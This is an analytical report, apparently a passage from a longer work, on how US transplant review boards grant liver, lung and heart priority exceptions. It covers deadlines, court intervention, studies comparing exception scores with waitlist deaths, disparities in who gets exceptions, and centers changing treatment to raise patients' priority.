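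Including automatic approvals removes this distortion, and the share of first requests that ended in denial still rose from 6.3% to 16.1%. Either reviewers had become stricter or centers were sending weaker requests. Stricter review seems more likely, since four votes out of five is a demanding standard and the new guidance listed cases to refuse. For comparison, Britain's single National Appeals Panel approved 86% of the 149 appeals it received between 2011 and 2020, according to *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*.

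The median time from request to decision also fell, from 5.02 days to 3.73, and three-quarters of cases were decided within six days.

Foutz broke down approval rates by type of board, not region, so the report cannot show whether similar patients now get similar decisions wherever they live. The end of the regional agreements makes that plausible, but the outcome of a request now depends on which five reviewers the computer picks, and two strict ones are enough to have it denied.

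Outcomes for patients who were denied exceptions are more worrying than the report suggests. Among patients whose first request was denied, deaths and removals for being too sick rose from 10.0 per 100 person-years under the regional boards to 20.1 under the national board. Foutz treated the rise as statistically insignificant because the two confidence intervals overlap, but they overlap only between 15.5 and 15.8. Comparing the counts directly (18 events in 180 person-years against 64 in 318) gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is a poor explanation. The pandemic could account for part of the increase, as could a change in which patients requested exceptions. The later rate was also close to the 18.4 for patients who never had an exception, which suggests that the national board was denying patients at ordinary risk, whereas the regional boards had mostly denied patients at low risk.

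### When reviewers miss the deadline

If the liver board reaches no decision within 21 days, the patient gets the requested score. The same happens if the board misses its deadline on the first appeal, if the Appeals Review Team misses its deadline, or if the team twice fails to get five members onto a call.

Approving a request when reviewers miss the deadline is reasonable in one respect. The patient and the center have done what the OPTN asked of them, and refusing the request because a reviewer didn't vote would be hard to defend. But approval can move other patients down the list, and they had no more to do with the delay than the applicant did. The OPTN mostly avoided this problem by reassigning cases when a reviewer was late. Patients received a score because of a missed deadline 323 times in the last two years of the regional boards, and eight times in the two years Foutz studied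 under the national board.

The lung board is smaller and faster. Centers can ask it to change any part of the Composite Allocation Score except the points for placement efficiency. OPTN's *Revise Lung Review Board Guidelines, Guidance, and Policy for Continuous Distribution* (2022) gave the board five days to answer a request and five more for an appeal. If it misses either deadline, the patient gets the requested score. A final appeal goes to the lung committee, which must decide within 14 days. Before this change, the committee considered appeals at its next scheduled meeting, which could have meant a long wait for a patient on a ventilator.

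Under OPTN's *Lung Review Board Operational Guidelines*, up to nine reviewers get each case, and a majority of the votes cast decides it. If only one reviewer has voted when the five days run out, that vote decides the case. If no one has voted, the case is approved. A tie also counts as approval, both at this stage and on the final appeal to the committee.

| | Liver | Lung | Adult heart |
|---|---|---|---|
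| Who votes | Five reviewers from a national board | Up to nine reviewers from a national board | The board of another region |
| Votes needed | Four of five | Majority of votes cast; a tie approves | Majority; the chair breaks ties |
| Higher priority during first review | No | No | Yes |
| If the board misses its deadline | Requested score | Requested score | Patient already has the status |

A liver patient who is renewing an exception has more protection than the table suggests, because a patient whose center files on time keeps the existing score until the board acts.

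### Heart patients move up before the review

Adult heart exceptions still go to regional boards, but the OPTN sends each region's requests to a different region, according to UNOS's *Review boards*. From October 2025 to September 2026, for instance, Region 6 reviewed requests from Region 1. The larger difference from liver exceptions is that a heart patient gets the requested status as soon as the center submits the form.

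Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, measured how often patients received a heart before a board reviewed their exception request. They followed 11,508 adults whose centers requested an exception between October 2018 and May 2025, a period when exceptions grew to about 30 to 40% of heart listings. Requests took a median of three days to reach the boards. By then, 3,007 of the patients (26.1%) already had a new heart. The boards later denied requests for 174 of them.

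Ahn and colleagues then used match runs to estimate where these patients would have ranked without the exception. For the 163 of 174 hearts with data, they found that 11,374 other candidates could have received an offer first. That total overstates the harm, because it works out at about 70 candidates per heart, and each heart could have saved only one of them. Within six weeks, 34% of the 11,374 had received a transplant and 1.4% had died or become too sick for one. The harm is still serious, because 163 hearts probably went to the wrong people.

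One argument for reviewing requests afterwards is that a patient in the highest status may die during the review. Ahn and colleagues argue that the OPTN should instead review them in advance, as it does for livers, because only about 1% of applicants died or became too sick for a transplant before the board received the form. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because these patients already had the higher status and a quarter of them got a heart within days because of it. Some would have died if they had waited at a lower status. But a board that answered within a day or two would add little risk, and with 96.9% of requests approved, most applicants would lose only that time.

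Older heart rules gave physicians even more power. *Allocation of Thoracic Organs*, the OPTN policy dated February 1, 2013, allowed an exception at Status 1A, then the most urgent tier, for 14 days at a time. Extending it required the regional board's approval. If the board refused, the patient's physician could still list the patient at Status 1A. The case then went automatically to the OPTN's thoracic committee, which could refer it to the Membership and Professional Standards Committee, which investigates members for breaking the rules. The liver rules gave physicians a similar power after a conference call with the regional board.

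For livers, the override ended when the national board opened in May 2019. Under the six-status heart system that began in October 2018, a center can only accept a denial or appeal it, according to Ahn and colleagues. The patient keeps the requested status throughout the appeal, first before the regional board and then before the heart committee. Physicians can no longer formally overrule their colleagues, but appealing has much of the same practical effect because the patient can receive a heart while the appeal is pending. If a center transplants a patient after a denial, the OPTN refers the center to the heart committee and possibly to the membership committee, which can put a program on probation. Nobody has published what happened in the 174 cases.

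### Which requests need a reviewer at all

If most requests succeed, the OPTN could let the computer approve more of them. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) covers 4,179 first requests that centers submitted between July 2022 and July 2024 and that went to reviewers because the computer had not approved them. Its authors include Scott Biggins, who heads liver medicine at UPMC, a hospital system in Pittsburgh, and chairs the OPTN's liver committee. Reviewers approved 84% of the requests and denied 15%. Centers withdrew the other 1% after approval.

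The denied patients had more aggressive disease. Their alpha-fetoprotein averaged 44.9 nanograms per milliliter when the center applied, compared with 15.5 for approved patients. Their tumors were also slightly more numerous (an average of 1.1 compared with 1.0) and slightly larger (0.8 centimeters compared with 0.6). Biggins concludes that "the automation didn't go too far," because human reviewers still saw the complicated cases and denied the worst of them. Biggins also argues that a more efficient system would give centers more freedom to request exceptions.

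The first conclusion is fair but limited. The results show that reviewers were reacting to the cancer, which is reassuring, but not which of the roughly 3,500 approvals a computer could have made safely. Both groups' average alpha-fetoprotein was far below the cutoff of 1,000, and their tumors differed very little in size and number, so no simple threshold on these measures would separate the groups well. It is also not obviously good for centers to request exceptions more freely, since the OPTN had spent years trying to reduce the advantage exceptions gave.

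Asking reviewers which cases keep coming back is a better way to find ones to automate. Members of the liver committee described some at a meeting in August, according to a summary by OPTN (2025). One group had treatment seven months earlier, have no visible tumor and want to skip the six-month wait. Another common group had no detectable tumor two years after starting immunotherapy. The OPTN could write a rule for the first group fairly easily, because the rule would depend on dates and scans. For the immunotherapy group, a committee member suggested better guidance, which seems right while the evidence is still preliminary.

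A programming error in automatic approval affects every patient who fits the same pattern until somebody notices, whereas a careless reviewer affects one request at a time, and four colleagues are looking at the same file. HRSA's *Correction Made to Automated Approval Process for Certain HCC Exception Candidates* describes such an error in the category for tumors of 1 to 2 centimeters. Patients were supposed to meet three criteria, but the computer approved some who did not meet them all. An update on October 25 fixed the fault.

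One OPTN check applies to both kinds of approval. After transplanting a patient with an HCC exception, the center must submit a pathology report on the removed liver within 60 days. If more than 10% of a program's reports in a year show neither cancer nor signs of treatment for it, the liver committee reviews the program's evidence.

### A court order for one child

A review board could grant only what the rules allowed, which was not always what the patient needed. This happened in 2013 to Sarah Murnaghan, a 10-year-old with cystic fibrosis who was waiting for lungs at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The OPTN ranked lung candidates aged 12 and over by the lung allocation score. *Allocation of Thoracic Organs* set out a different system for younger children, who had no such score and received offers according to a simpler urgency category. They had first priority for lungs from young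 donors, but there are very few of those. They were offered an adult's lungs only after every suitable candidate aged 12 or over in the same area, however sick the child was. A review board could change a child's urgency category but could not move the child into the adult ranking.

The OPTN had set the age limit because so few young children receive lungs that statisticians could not reliably estimate their survival with the adult formula, and because surgeons usually have to cut an adult's lungs down to fit a child. Murnaghan's doctors were willing to do that. Her parents asked Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, to suspend the rule. Sebelius asked the OPTN to review its policy but refused to step in for one patient, pointing out that about 40 other people in Pennsylvania were in the most urgent group.

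The family sued, and on June 5, 2013, federal judge Michael Baylson ordered Sebelius to have the OPTN stop applying the under-12 rule to Murnaghan. The next day Baylson extended the order to Javier Acosta, an 11-year-old at the same hospital. On June 10 the OPTN's executive committee created an exception for all children under 12 at an emergency meeting. For the next year, a center could ask the lung review board to rank a child among the adolescents and adults without removing the child from the children's list.

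Murnaghan received an adult's lungs on June 12. They failed almost at once, and surgeons transplanted a second pair three days later. She went home that August. The court never made a final ruling on whether the age limit was lawful.

Defenders of the court's intervention could point out that Murnaghan had no other recourse, because the boards had no power to grant her request and the one official who might have acted had declined. The order removed an age barrier and left her to compete on medical urgency, so the judge did not have to decide whether she was sicker than anyone else. Courts do something close to this in any discrimination case. The OPTN had a workable exception ready within five days, which is some evidence that the complaint had merit.

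The objection is that the people ahead of her were not in court. A judge hearing an emergency motion sees one dying child and a government lawyer, while the adults who may be passed over for a pair of lungs are anonymous and do not know about the hearing. Families with lawyers and access to the press are also more likely to get such a hearing. Each order encourages other families to seek one, as Acosta's did within a day. She eventually received two pairs of lungs, but surgeons also retransplant adults after a failed graft, and nobody could have known on June 5 that the first pair would fail.

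The objection is strongest against a court that ranks patients, and Baylson came close to doing that by suspending the rule only for named children. The executive committee's exception was fairer because any center could use it and transplant doctors would judge each request. The committee probably would not have created it that June without the lawsuit. The OPTN's board made the exception permanent in 2014.

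The Composite Allocation Score has since put children and adults in a single ranking. At least four of the 13 programs with seats on the lung review board must have transplanted a child under 12 in the past five years, and the OPTN gives their representatives priority when it assigns children's cases.

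## Whether exceptions went to the patients at greatest risk

A review board rarely learns whether it judged a patient correctly. If it grants a high score, the patient usually gets an organ, and nobody can observe what would have happened without one. Researchers with records of thousands of patients can assess scores more reliably, because some patients die while waiting and a good score should rank those patients highest.

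### Comparing deaths at the same score

Suppose an adult has a MELD score of 12 based on blood tests, and the transplant center obtains an exception score of 25. If the center was right, patients like this one should die at about the same rate as patients with a lab score of 25. If they die no faster than patients with a lab score of 12, the center identified no danger that the blood tests had missed. A rate in between would mean that the formula understated the danger but the center asked for too high a score.

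Studies report the comparison as a hazard ratio, which is the death rate among people still waiting in one group divided by the rate in the other. A ratio of 0.5 means the first group's rate is half the second's. Most studies also count patients as deaths if they leave the list because they are too sick for surgery.

Researchers also use the concordance index, or c-index. They take every pair of patients in which one died while the other was still alive and waiting, and calculate the share of these pairs in which the one who died had the higher score. Random scores would give an index of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Researchers calculate the index for both the lab scores and the allocation scores, which the match run used. If exceptions add information about risk, the allocation scores should have the higher index.

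The standard exception for liver cancer reflects the risk that the tumor will grow, so deaths on the waiting list are a poor test of it. They are a fairer test of nonstandard exceptions, because centers justify those by comparing the patient with others at the requested score.

### How transplants hide deaths

Once a patient receives a transplant, no one can observe whether they would have died waiting, a problem statisticians call censoring. Suppose that patients in two groups all face a 1% risk of death for each day they wait, but each day surgeons transplant 1% of the patients still waiting in the first group and 9% in the second. About half of the first group will die on the list, compared with about a tenth of the second. The second group has fewer deaths only because it gets organs faster, so death counts alone would make it look healthier than the first.

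A cause-specific hazard ratio avoids this mistake by counting each patient only until the transplant and dividing deaths by time spent waiting. In the example, this rate is the same in both groups. The Fine-Gray method, another common choice, keeps transplanted patients in the calculation as people who can no longer die on the list. Its ratio therefore reflects how many patients die on the list, which depends on how quickly patients get transplants as well as how sick they are.

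The cause-specific method still assumes that patients who left for a transplant faced the same risk as similar patients who stayed. If surgeons first transplant the people who seem about to collapse, those left behind are healthier than the whole group, and the group's estimated death rate is too low. Adjusting for recorded test results helps only if those results reflect what the surgeons saw.

Studies can also underestimate the death rate of patients with exceptions by counting them in the exception group from day one. A patient who gets an exception on day 40 must have survived the first 39 days, so including those days makes the group's death rate look too low. This error is called immortal time bias. The better studies move each patient into the exception group on the day the exception begins.

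### Children waiting for livers

*Nonstandard Exception Requests Impact Outcomes for Pediatric Liver Transplant Candidates* (Braun, Perito and colleagues, 2016) followed 2,581 children who joined the waiting list between 2009 and 2014. It excluded children who entered at Status 1 or with a standard exception. Centers requested a nonstandard exception for 44% of the rest.

| | Exception approved | Requested, never approved | No request |
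|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,060 | 74 | 1,447 |
| Median lab score on leaving the list | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Median allocation score on leaving the list | 30 | 18 | 16 |
| Received a transplant | 90.2% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| Died or became too sick within six months | 3.8% | 10.8% | 5.9% |

The children with approved exceptions had the mildest blood test results and by far the highest priority. After Braun and colleagues adjusted for lab score, age, diagnosis, ethnicity and insurance, these children were about as likely to die on the list as children for whom no exception was requested. The Fine-Gray hazard ratio was 1.02 for those aged 2 to 18 and 1.17 for younger children, with wide margins of error. This ratio also depends on how often children receive transplants, and approved children were more likely to get a liver, so some may have faced a higher risk of death that a transplant averted.

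In *Justifying Nonstandard Exception Requests for Pediatric Liver Transplant Candidates*, Perito, Braun and colleagues (2017) read 1,272 of the centers' written justifications, covering 1,138 children. Centers cited failure to thrive (poor growth) in 48% of first requests and explicitly mentioned the risk of death in about 40%. Boards approved both kinds of request more often than others, and were more likely to deny requests that cited impaired quality of life, enlarged veins that might bleed, confusion caused by liver disease, or trouble in another organ. But after adjustment for age, region and other factors, no justification made approval more likely, which suggests that something other than the written justification decided many cases.

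Centers also requested higher scores for children in regions where adults needed higher scores to get a liver, although the children's lab scores were similar across regions. A doctor trying to get a child transplanted has reason to do this, but a child's risk of death does not depend on local competition for livers. When a board first denied a request and later approved it, the center had usually changed the requested score but not the justification. Among 81 such children, the median requested score fell from 30 to 25, while any given justification was unchanged in at least 79% of cases.

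Children were more likely to die if their exception was justified by fluid overload or by complications of an earlier transplant that fell outside the standard criteria. Of 98 children with such complications, 11 died or became too sick for surgery, and eight of those 11 had approved exceptions. Failure to thrive, the most common justification, did not predict death. Perito and colleagues suggest that this may be because exceptions had given those children suitable priority, but the result would also fit if the children had never been in unusual danger.

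*The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* (2023) tested the scores more directly in 2,026 children with chronic liver failure who joined the list between June 2016 and September 2021. Within a week of listing, 19.9% had an exception, and 58.3% had one before they left the list. Among children with the same allocation score, those whose score came from blood tests died at 8.69 times the rate of those whose score came from an exception (95% confidence interval 4.71 to 16.03). The model let each child's score and exception change over time, so immortal time bias is unlikely to explain the difference.

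Lab scores also ranked the children better, with a c-index of 0.843 compared with 0.763 for allocation scores. The exceptions put about 80 more pairs per thousand in the wrong order. Censoring exaggerates this somewhat, because a child whom an exception saved from an early death drops out of the pairs that would have shown the exception was right. Explaining a ninefold difference this way would require a great many such children.

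A better defense of these exceptions is that the children's formula was flawed. Mark Roberts, a health policy professor at the University of Pittsburgh, led a study that found the PELD score "dramatically underestimates the risk of death in the next 90 days", according to UPMC (2018). Children compete with adults for many livers, so a center could reasonably want more points for almost any child. *The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* compared children only with other children, so it cannot show whether children ranked too low against adults. But if the formula ranks all children too low, case-by-case exceptions are a bad remedy, because they help only the children whose centers apply and leave the others further behind.

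### Adults waiting for livers

The adult study instead compared patients who received exceptions with patients whose blood tests were the same. *Association of Non-Standardized MELD Score Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality* (Ahn, Kwong and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 60,322 adults who joined the waitlist between June 2016 and April 2022, of whom 17.0% received a nonstandard exception. The exceptions raised the average score from 11.9 to 23.9.

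Adults with exceptions were probably in no more danger than their blood tests implied. Each point an exception added was associated with a 2% lower death rate, whereas the rate would have been higher than for others with the same lab score if centers had been identifying risk that the tests missed. The reduction would compound to about a fifth over 12 points, but the confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.96 to 1.00, so the difference may be close to zero. Allocation scores, which include exception points, also predicted deaths less well than lab scores (c-index 0.857 versus 0.889). The loss was smaller than for children, partly because fewer adults had exceptions.

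Earlier work had shown that adults with exceptions were less likely to die on the list, but faster transplants alone could have produced that result. Ahn, Kwong and colleagues used cause-specific ratios, which remove most of that effect but cannot rule out that surgeons transplanted the exception patients at greatest risk first. The study also provides little information about comfort or quality of life, and these can make a transplant the right treatment for someone with constant itching or a hugely enlarged liver even when it is not urgent.

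### Heart exceptions before and after 2018

Heart exceptions have produced the most disagreement. Golbus, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes*, studied 19,213 adults who joined the list between November 2015 and September 2021, roughly three years on either side of the change from three tiers to six. The share of heart transplants that went to patients with exceptions rose from 10.0% to 32.3% after the change, although the OPTN had expected the extra tiers to reduce exceptions.

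Patients with exceptions tended to get hearts faster in both periods, though not in every tier. Under the old rules, the advantage was clear only in the second tier, Status 1B, where their transplant rate was 32% higher than that of patients who met the standard criteria. After 2018, the advantage was largest in Status 4, where their rate was 75% higher. Patients with Status 2 exceptions received a fifth of all transplants, but they got hearts no faster than others in Status 2, so their advantage came from being placed in that tier.

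Before 2018, patients with and without exceptions died or deteriorated at similar rates within each tier, as they should if exceptions are accurate. Afterward, Status 1 patients with exceptions died or deteriorated at 0.60 times the rate of those without (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.99).

In *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023) asked how the groups would rank by death rate alone. Among 17,116 adults, they compared each group with Status 6, the least urgent active tier. The first two columns of figures below come from Golbus and colleagues and the last two from Coemans and colleagues.

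| Status | Death or removal, exception ÷ standard | Transplant rate, exception ÷ standard | Death rate of standard patients (Status 6 = 1) | Death rate of exception patients (Status 6 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.26 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Coemans and colleagues also found lower death rates among exception patients in Status 1 and Status 2 than among standard patients in the same status. But a Status 1 patient with an exception was still about three times as likely to die on a given day as a standard Status 2 patient, so moving all Status 1 exception patients to Status 2 would have matched their risk less well. In Status 3 and Status 4, exception patients were at greater risk than standard patients. Coemans and colleagues concluded that, on average, exceptions placed heart patients in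 the right status.

### Less sick, or rescued in time

The 0.60 for Status 1 has two possible explanations. Centers may have obtained exceptions for patients who were less sick than the tier requires. Or doctors may have recognized which patients were about to collapse and used exceptions to get them hearts in time. The registry would show few deaths in either case.

Faster transplants alone cannot explain the result, because Golbus and colleagues measured deaths per day of waiting. Exceptions could have lowered that rate only if surgeons reached the most fragile patients first. *Variability in Status 1 Exception Practices and Candidate Outcomes* (Narang, Cascino and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Among 2,123 Status 1 patients, those with exceptions got hearts within 30 days at nearly the same rate as the others (a ratio of 0.97), yet had a 31% lower risk of leaving the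 list through death or deterioration. If transplants explain that difference, surgeons must have been better at identifying the most fragile patients in the exception group, without transplanting that group any faster.

Golbus and colleagues also found that the difference was no longer statistically significant when they adjusted separately for kidney function, general physical function, race or pressure in the lung arteries. This suggests that the two groups differed in ways doctors could measure, but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval ended at 0.99, and a small change in the estimate could move it past 1. They also raise the possibility that the standard patients were dying of complications from extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs and is a common route into Status 1.

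Researchers can calculate predicted risk even for a patient who got a heart the next day, which partly avoids the problem of censoring. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, used a 50-point score based on blood tests and the use of certain heart devices. In Status 1, 33% of exception patients scored below 40, compared with 2% of standard patients. In Status 2, the figures were 41% and 19%. A score below 40 doesn't mean a patient was well, only that they were outside the riskiest fifth of the patients used to build the score. But about one in ten exception patients in each tier scored below 20, and it is hard to see why they belonged in those tiers.

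The device data conflict, however. Fatma and colleagues recorded ECMO in 72% of standard Status 1 patients and only 5% of those with exceptions. Coemans and colleagues found 70% and 54% when patients first joined the list. For balloon pumps in Status 2 exception patients, the first study reported 3.5% and the second 38%. The two studies selected patients differently, but gaps this large suggest that the first may have missed devices in exception patients. ECMO adds to the risk score, so some of these patients may have been sicker than they appeared.

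The evidence suggests that many Status 1 and Status 2 exceptions went to patients somewhat less sick than those who met the standard criteria, and that a minority went to patients who were much less sick. It does not support treating these exceptions as generally unfounded, because the patients who received them were, as a group, in far more danger than patients in the tier below.

The results for children are less favorable. *Status Exceptions and Misalignment of Medical Urgency in U.S. Pediatric Heart Transplantation* (Ahn, Attia and colleagues, 2026) followed 6,026 children from March 2016 to March 2025, 27.7% of whom received exceptions. The children with exceptions died or deteriorated at 0.41 times the rate of those who met the standard criteria. Removing the exceptions would have improved the c-index from 0.694 to 0.713. A national board took over pediatric heart reviews in 2021, but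 the gap in death rates did not change detectably.

### Lung exceptions and pulmonary hypertension

Lung exceptions often involve pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs that strains the right side of the heart. A lung score based mainly on breathing can miss a failing heart. OPTN guidance for American centers therefore supports a higher score for a patient who is deteriorating on the best available treatment and whose heart measurements pass set limits. One limit is a pressure above 15 millimeters of mercury in the right atrium, the chamber where blood returns to the heart. These criteria are more specific than "risk of death" in a written request, but meeting them does not show that the patient received the right score.

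Eurotransplant has been much stricter than the American boards. At least three lung transplant experts review each request, and three must approve it, according to *Exceptional LAS requests in Eurotransplant*. *Requests for Exceptional LAS in Eurotransplant* reports that reviewers approved the first request for 97 of 256 patients (38%) between December 2011 and July 2019.

Outcomes for Eurotransplant patients with pulmonary arterial hypertension suggest that at least the requests for exceptions came from people in real danger. Of 167 patients who stayed on the ordinary score until they received lungs or died, 25 (15%) died waiting. So did 7 of the 33 patients with an approved exception (21%) and 8 of the 28 whose requests the reviewers declined (29%). Among patients who received lungs, those with approved exceptions waited 17 days and those whose requests were declined waited 39. In the first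 90 days after surgery, 36.8% of the declined patients died, compared with 19.2% of the approved patients and 10.1% of those who had never asked for an exception.

These groups are very small, and the difference between 21% and 29% could easily be chance. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the one for livers. Patients whose centers requested exceptions did worse than those whose centers did not, and patients the board denied seem to have been no healthier than those it approved. A board can therefore deny most requests and still be bad at identifying which patients need an exception.

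### Who obtained an exception

The use of exception requests varied widely among transplant centers. In their study of hearts transplanted before review, Ahn and colleagues found that the share of a center's adult heart patients with an exception request ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 25.9%. The centers at the extremes may be small programs with few patients. But patients cannot file requests themselves, so those at a center that seldom files them may never have their case considered by a board.

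Insurance and ethnicity also predicted which children needing livers got a request. Percentages published by Braun and colleagues imply that centers filed one for about 40% of children with public insurance and 48% of the rest, and for about 39% of Hispanic children and 48% of white children. Yet after adjustment for other factors, children with public insurance were 1.52 times as likely to die on the list or become too sick for a transplant, and Hispanic children were 1.66 times as likely.

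Boards did not add to the insurance gap, since they were more likely to deny requests for privately insured children, whose centers may have been more willing to submit weak cases. Boards were also more likely to deny a first request for a girl. Girls made up 63.9% of the children whose first request was denied and 53.6% of those whose first request was approved. Age could explain some of this, since the children with denials had a median age of 10 and those with approvals a median age of 1.

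Among adult heart transplant candidates, the racial pattern reversed after 2018. Golbus and colleagues found that Black patients had 0.38 times the odds of white patients of joining the list with an exception before 2018, and 1.28 times the odds afterward. Both figures are adjusted for diagnosis, devices and heart measurements, so the new tier for some rarer heart diseases does not fully explain the change. Men and women had similar odds in both periods.

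Exceptions can also crowd out patients who can accept only some donor hearts, a disadvantage that exceptions do nothing to fix. A growing queue in Status 1, the top tier, is hardest on these patients. Narang and colleagues found that exceptions made up more than half of Status 1 listings in 2024. Within Status 1, patients with blood type O, who can accept hearts only from type O donors, got transplants more slowly and were more likely to die or deteriorate. So were patients whose immune systems would reject hearts from many donors.

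### What happened after a denial

Braun and colleagues found that among children aged 2 to 18 who needed livers, those whose centers requested exceptions and never got one were 2.99 times as likely to die on the list or become too sick for a transplant as those with no request (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 7.07). They found no such difference in younger children. Among children of all ages who received a transplant, those with no approval had 2.43 times the risk of death afterward, although the confidence interval just includes 1.

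Only nine of the 74 children who never got an approval died on the list or became too sick, so the estimate is imprecise. The grouping also creates a bias, because a child who survives a denial may be approved later and move into the approved group, while a child who dies first stays in the "never approved" group. Braun and colleagues checked whether these children had died too soon to reapply and found no significant difference in waiting times, but with nine cases the check could have missed a large difference. When they grouped children by the first decision, which later events cannot change, those with a denial had a ratio of only 1.12, a difference well within what chance could produce.

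The boards may still have refused exceptions to some of the children who most needed them. In the overlapping group that Perito and colleagues studied, the 42 children with only denials had a median lab score of 15.5 when they joined the list, compared with 9 for those with only approvals. The children with denials were older and came disproportionately from Region 5, a strict region, so the difference in scores could reflect where and when boards denied requests more than any judgment about the child.

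Centers often tried again after the national board denied a request. *The Pediatric National Liver Review Board* (Foutz, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) examined 207 denials from the board's first ten and a half months. In 97% of them, reviewers thought that the center had asked for too many points, had given too little information, or both. These denials involved 128 children. Centers appealed for 64 and filed a new request for 38, usually asking for fewer points, and most of these attempts succeeded. By July 2020, 89 of the 128 had received a liver and three had died or become too sick for a transplant. Some had been followed for only a few months, but these figures don't suggest that a first denial usually led to either of those last two outcomes.

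Adult heart patients who were denied exceptions seem to have been slightly less sick than those who were approved. Ahn and colleagues found a median risk score of 36 for denied patients and 39 for approved patients, on the same 50-point scale that Fatma and colleagues used. They also looked at 174 patients who received a heart before the board reviewed and denied their requests, and estimated the status each would have held without the request. Of the 74 who received a heart at Status 1, 48 would have been in Status 2, a modest promotion. Of the 86 at Status 2, 43 would have been in Status 4 and 24 in Status 6.

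## Changing treatment to raise a patient's priority

A center that requests an exception has to tell a review board that it wants more priority for the patient. Where priority depends on treatment, a doctor can raise it by ordering more treatment, without asking anyone. This kind of gaming is hard to spot in any one patient's chart, so researchers have studied how treatment changed across many hospitals when the rules changed.

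### Intensive care and the liver list

Before MELD, a liver patient in an intensive care unit ranked ahead of every patient in the same OPO's area who was not in one, however sick the others were. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) recounts newspaper reports that patients of the University of Illinois program in Chicago who were supposedly in intensive care spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university later paid $2 million over the allegations. Such conduct is closer to falsification than to gaming. A center that actually admits patients to intensive care, but before they need it, is much harder to detect.

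Snyder looked for this by comparing the year before MELD removed the intensive care criterion in early 2002 with the year after. The average MELD score of recipients rose from 18.3 to 20.0, so more of them should have needed intensive care. But the share who came to surgery from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, dropping sharply as soon as the rule changed. The fall was much steeper in areas where liver centers competed.

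| | Areas with one liver center | Areas with several |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, year before | 13.8% | 26.8% |
| Recipients from intensive care, year after | 10.4% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD of those recipients, year before | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| Average MELD of those recipients, year after | 30.7 | 31.3 |

Before the change, competing centers had a larger share of their recipients in intensive care than other centers did, and those recipients were healthier than intensive care recipients elsewhere. Afterward, the difference in intensive care use mostly disappeared, and so did the difference in health. A change in the patients does not easily explain this, because their illness did not depend on how many nearby hospitals performed transplants.

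More surprisingly, Snyder found no sign that the sickest patients had been losing livers to healthier patients. If competing centers had been moving healthier patients up the list, the average MELD at transplant should have risen most in their areas once they could no longer do so, but it did not. The estimates allow for a rise of at most 0.66 points for each additional center.

Snyder's explanation is that the centers canceled each other out. Suppose center A has patients with scores of 30 and 20, and center B has patients with scores of 28 and 18. If only A uses intensive care to raise priority, and it admits both its patients, its patient with a score of 20 outranks B's patient with 28. If each center admits only its sickest patient, the livers go first to the patients with 30 and 28, which is the right order, but the centers have filled two expensive beds without changing that order.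 Neither center could safely stop alone, because its sickest patient would lose priority.

This is reassuring only about averages, because a center that refused to change treatment to raise its patients' priority could have lost livers to equally sick patients elsewhere without affecting the average score. Snyder also warns that the study cannot prove that competition caused the behavior, since areas with many centers differ in other ways.

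Heart centers seem to have behaved similarly. Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues found in *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* (2004) that areas with more competition had more patients in the most urgent category. After the OPTN tightened the criteria for that category in 1999, the association was no longer statistically significant. Scanlon and colleagues took this as a sign that the new rules had worked. They may be right, but an association can lose significance without disappearing, and they had only aggregate data, with no measure of how sick individual patients were.

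### Hearts kept the treatment rule

The liver system stopped ranking patients by treatment in 2002, but the heart system continued to. Until 2018, a patient could reach Status 1A, then the top tier, by receiving two inotropes (intravenous drugs that make the heart pump harder) while doctors monitored pressures through a catheter in the heart. The cardiologists Khazanie and Drazner (2019) recall in *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy* that doctors used these catheters more after the rules began to reward it.

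The catheters that qualified patients for Status 1A, the top priority, could damage blood vessels. A passage quoted in *gaming waiting list for heart transplant* (2016) lists damage that ruled out further catheters among the major grounds for Status 1A exceptions. A patient injured by the catheters could therefore keep top priority without them.

The rule also seems to have affected who got hearts. In *Transplant Center Practices and the Survival Benefit of Organ Transplantation*, Parker (2021) studied 29,199 adults who joined the heart transplant waiting list between 2006 and 2015. Parker estimated each patient's chance of surviving five years with and without a transplant, and called the difference the survival benefit. The average benefit was significantly above the norm at 31 centers and significantly below it at 30.

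About 77% of recipients at both groups of centers were expected to survive five years after surgery. Without a transplant, 29% of patients at the high-benefit centers would have survived that long, compared with 39% at the low-benefit centers. The low-benefit centers were transplanting healthier people, and they gave 63% of recipients treatments that qualified them for Status 1A, compared with 50% at the high-benefit centers. They also more often gave balloon pumps or high-dose inotropes to patients whose measurements did not meet the definition of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to sustain the other organs. These are estimates from a model, and a center's patients may differ in ways the registry does not record. Still, they suggest that the effects of gaming the heart tiers did not simply offset each other across centers.

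### Six tiers and the treatments that earn them

The OPTN replaced the three tiers with six in October 2018. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* (Quader, Patel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the old Status 1A had grouped patients close to death on ECMO with fairly stable patients on inotropes. The new policy separated these groups and added blood pressure and blood flow requirements for some treatments, but treatment remained the main way into the upper tiers.

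| Status | Main ways to qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO; surgically placed pumps for both sides of the heart that keep the patient in the hospital; a life-threatening heart rhythm |
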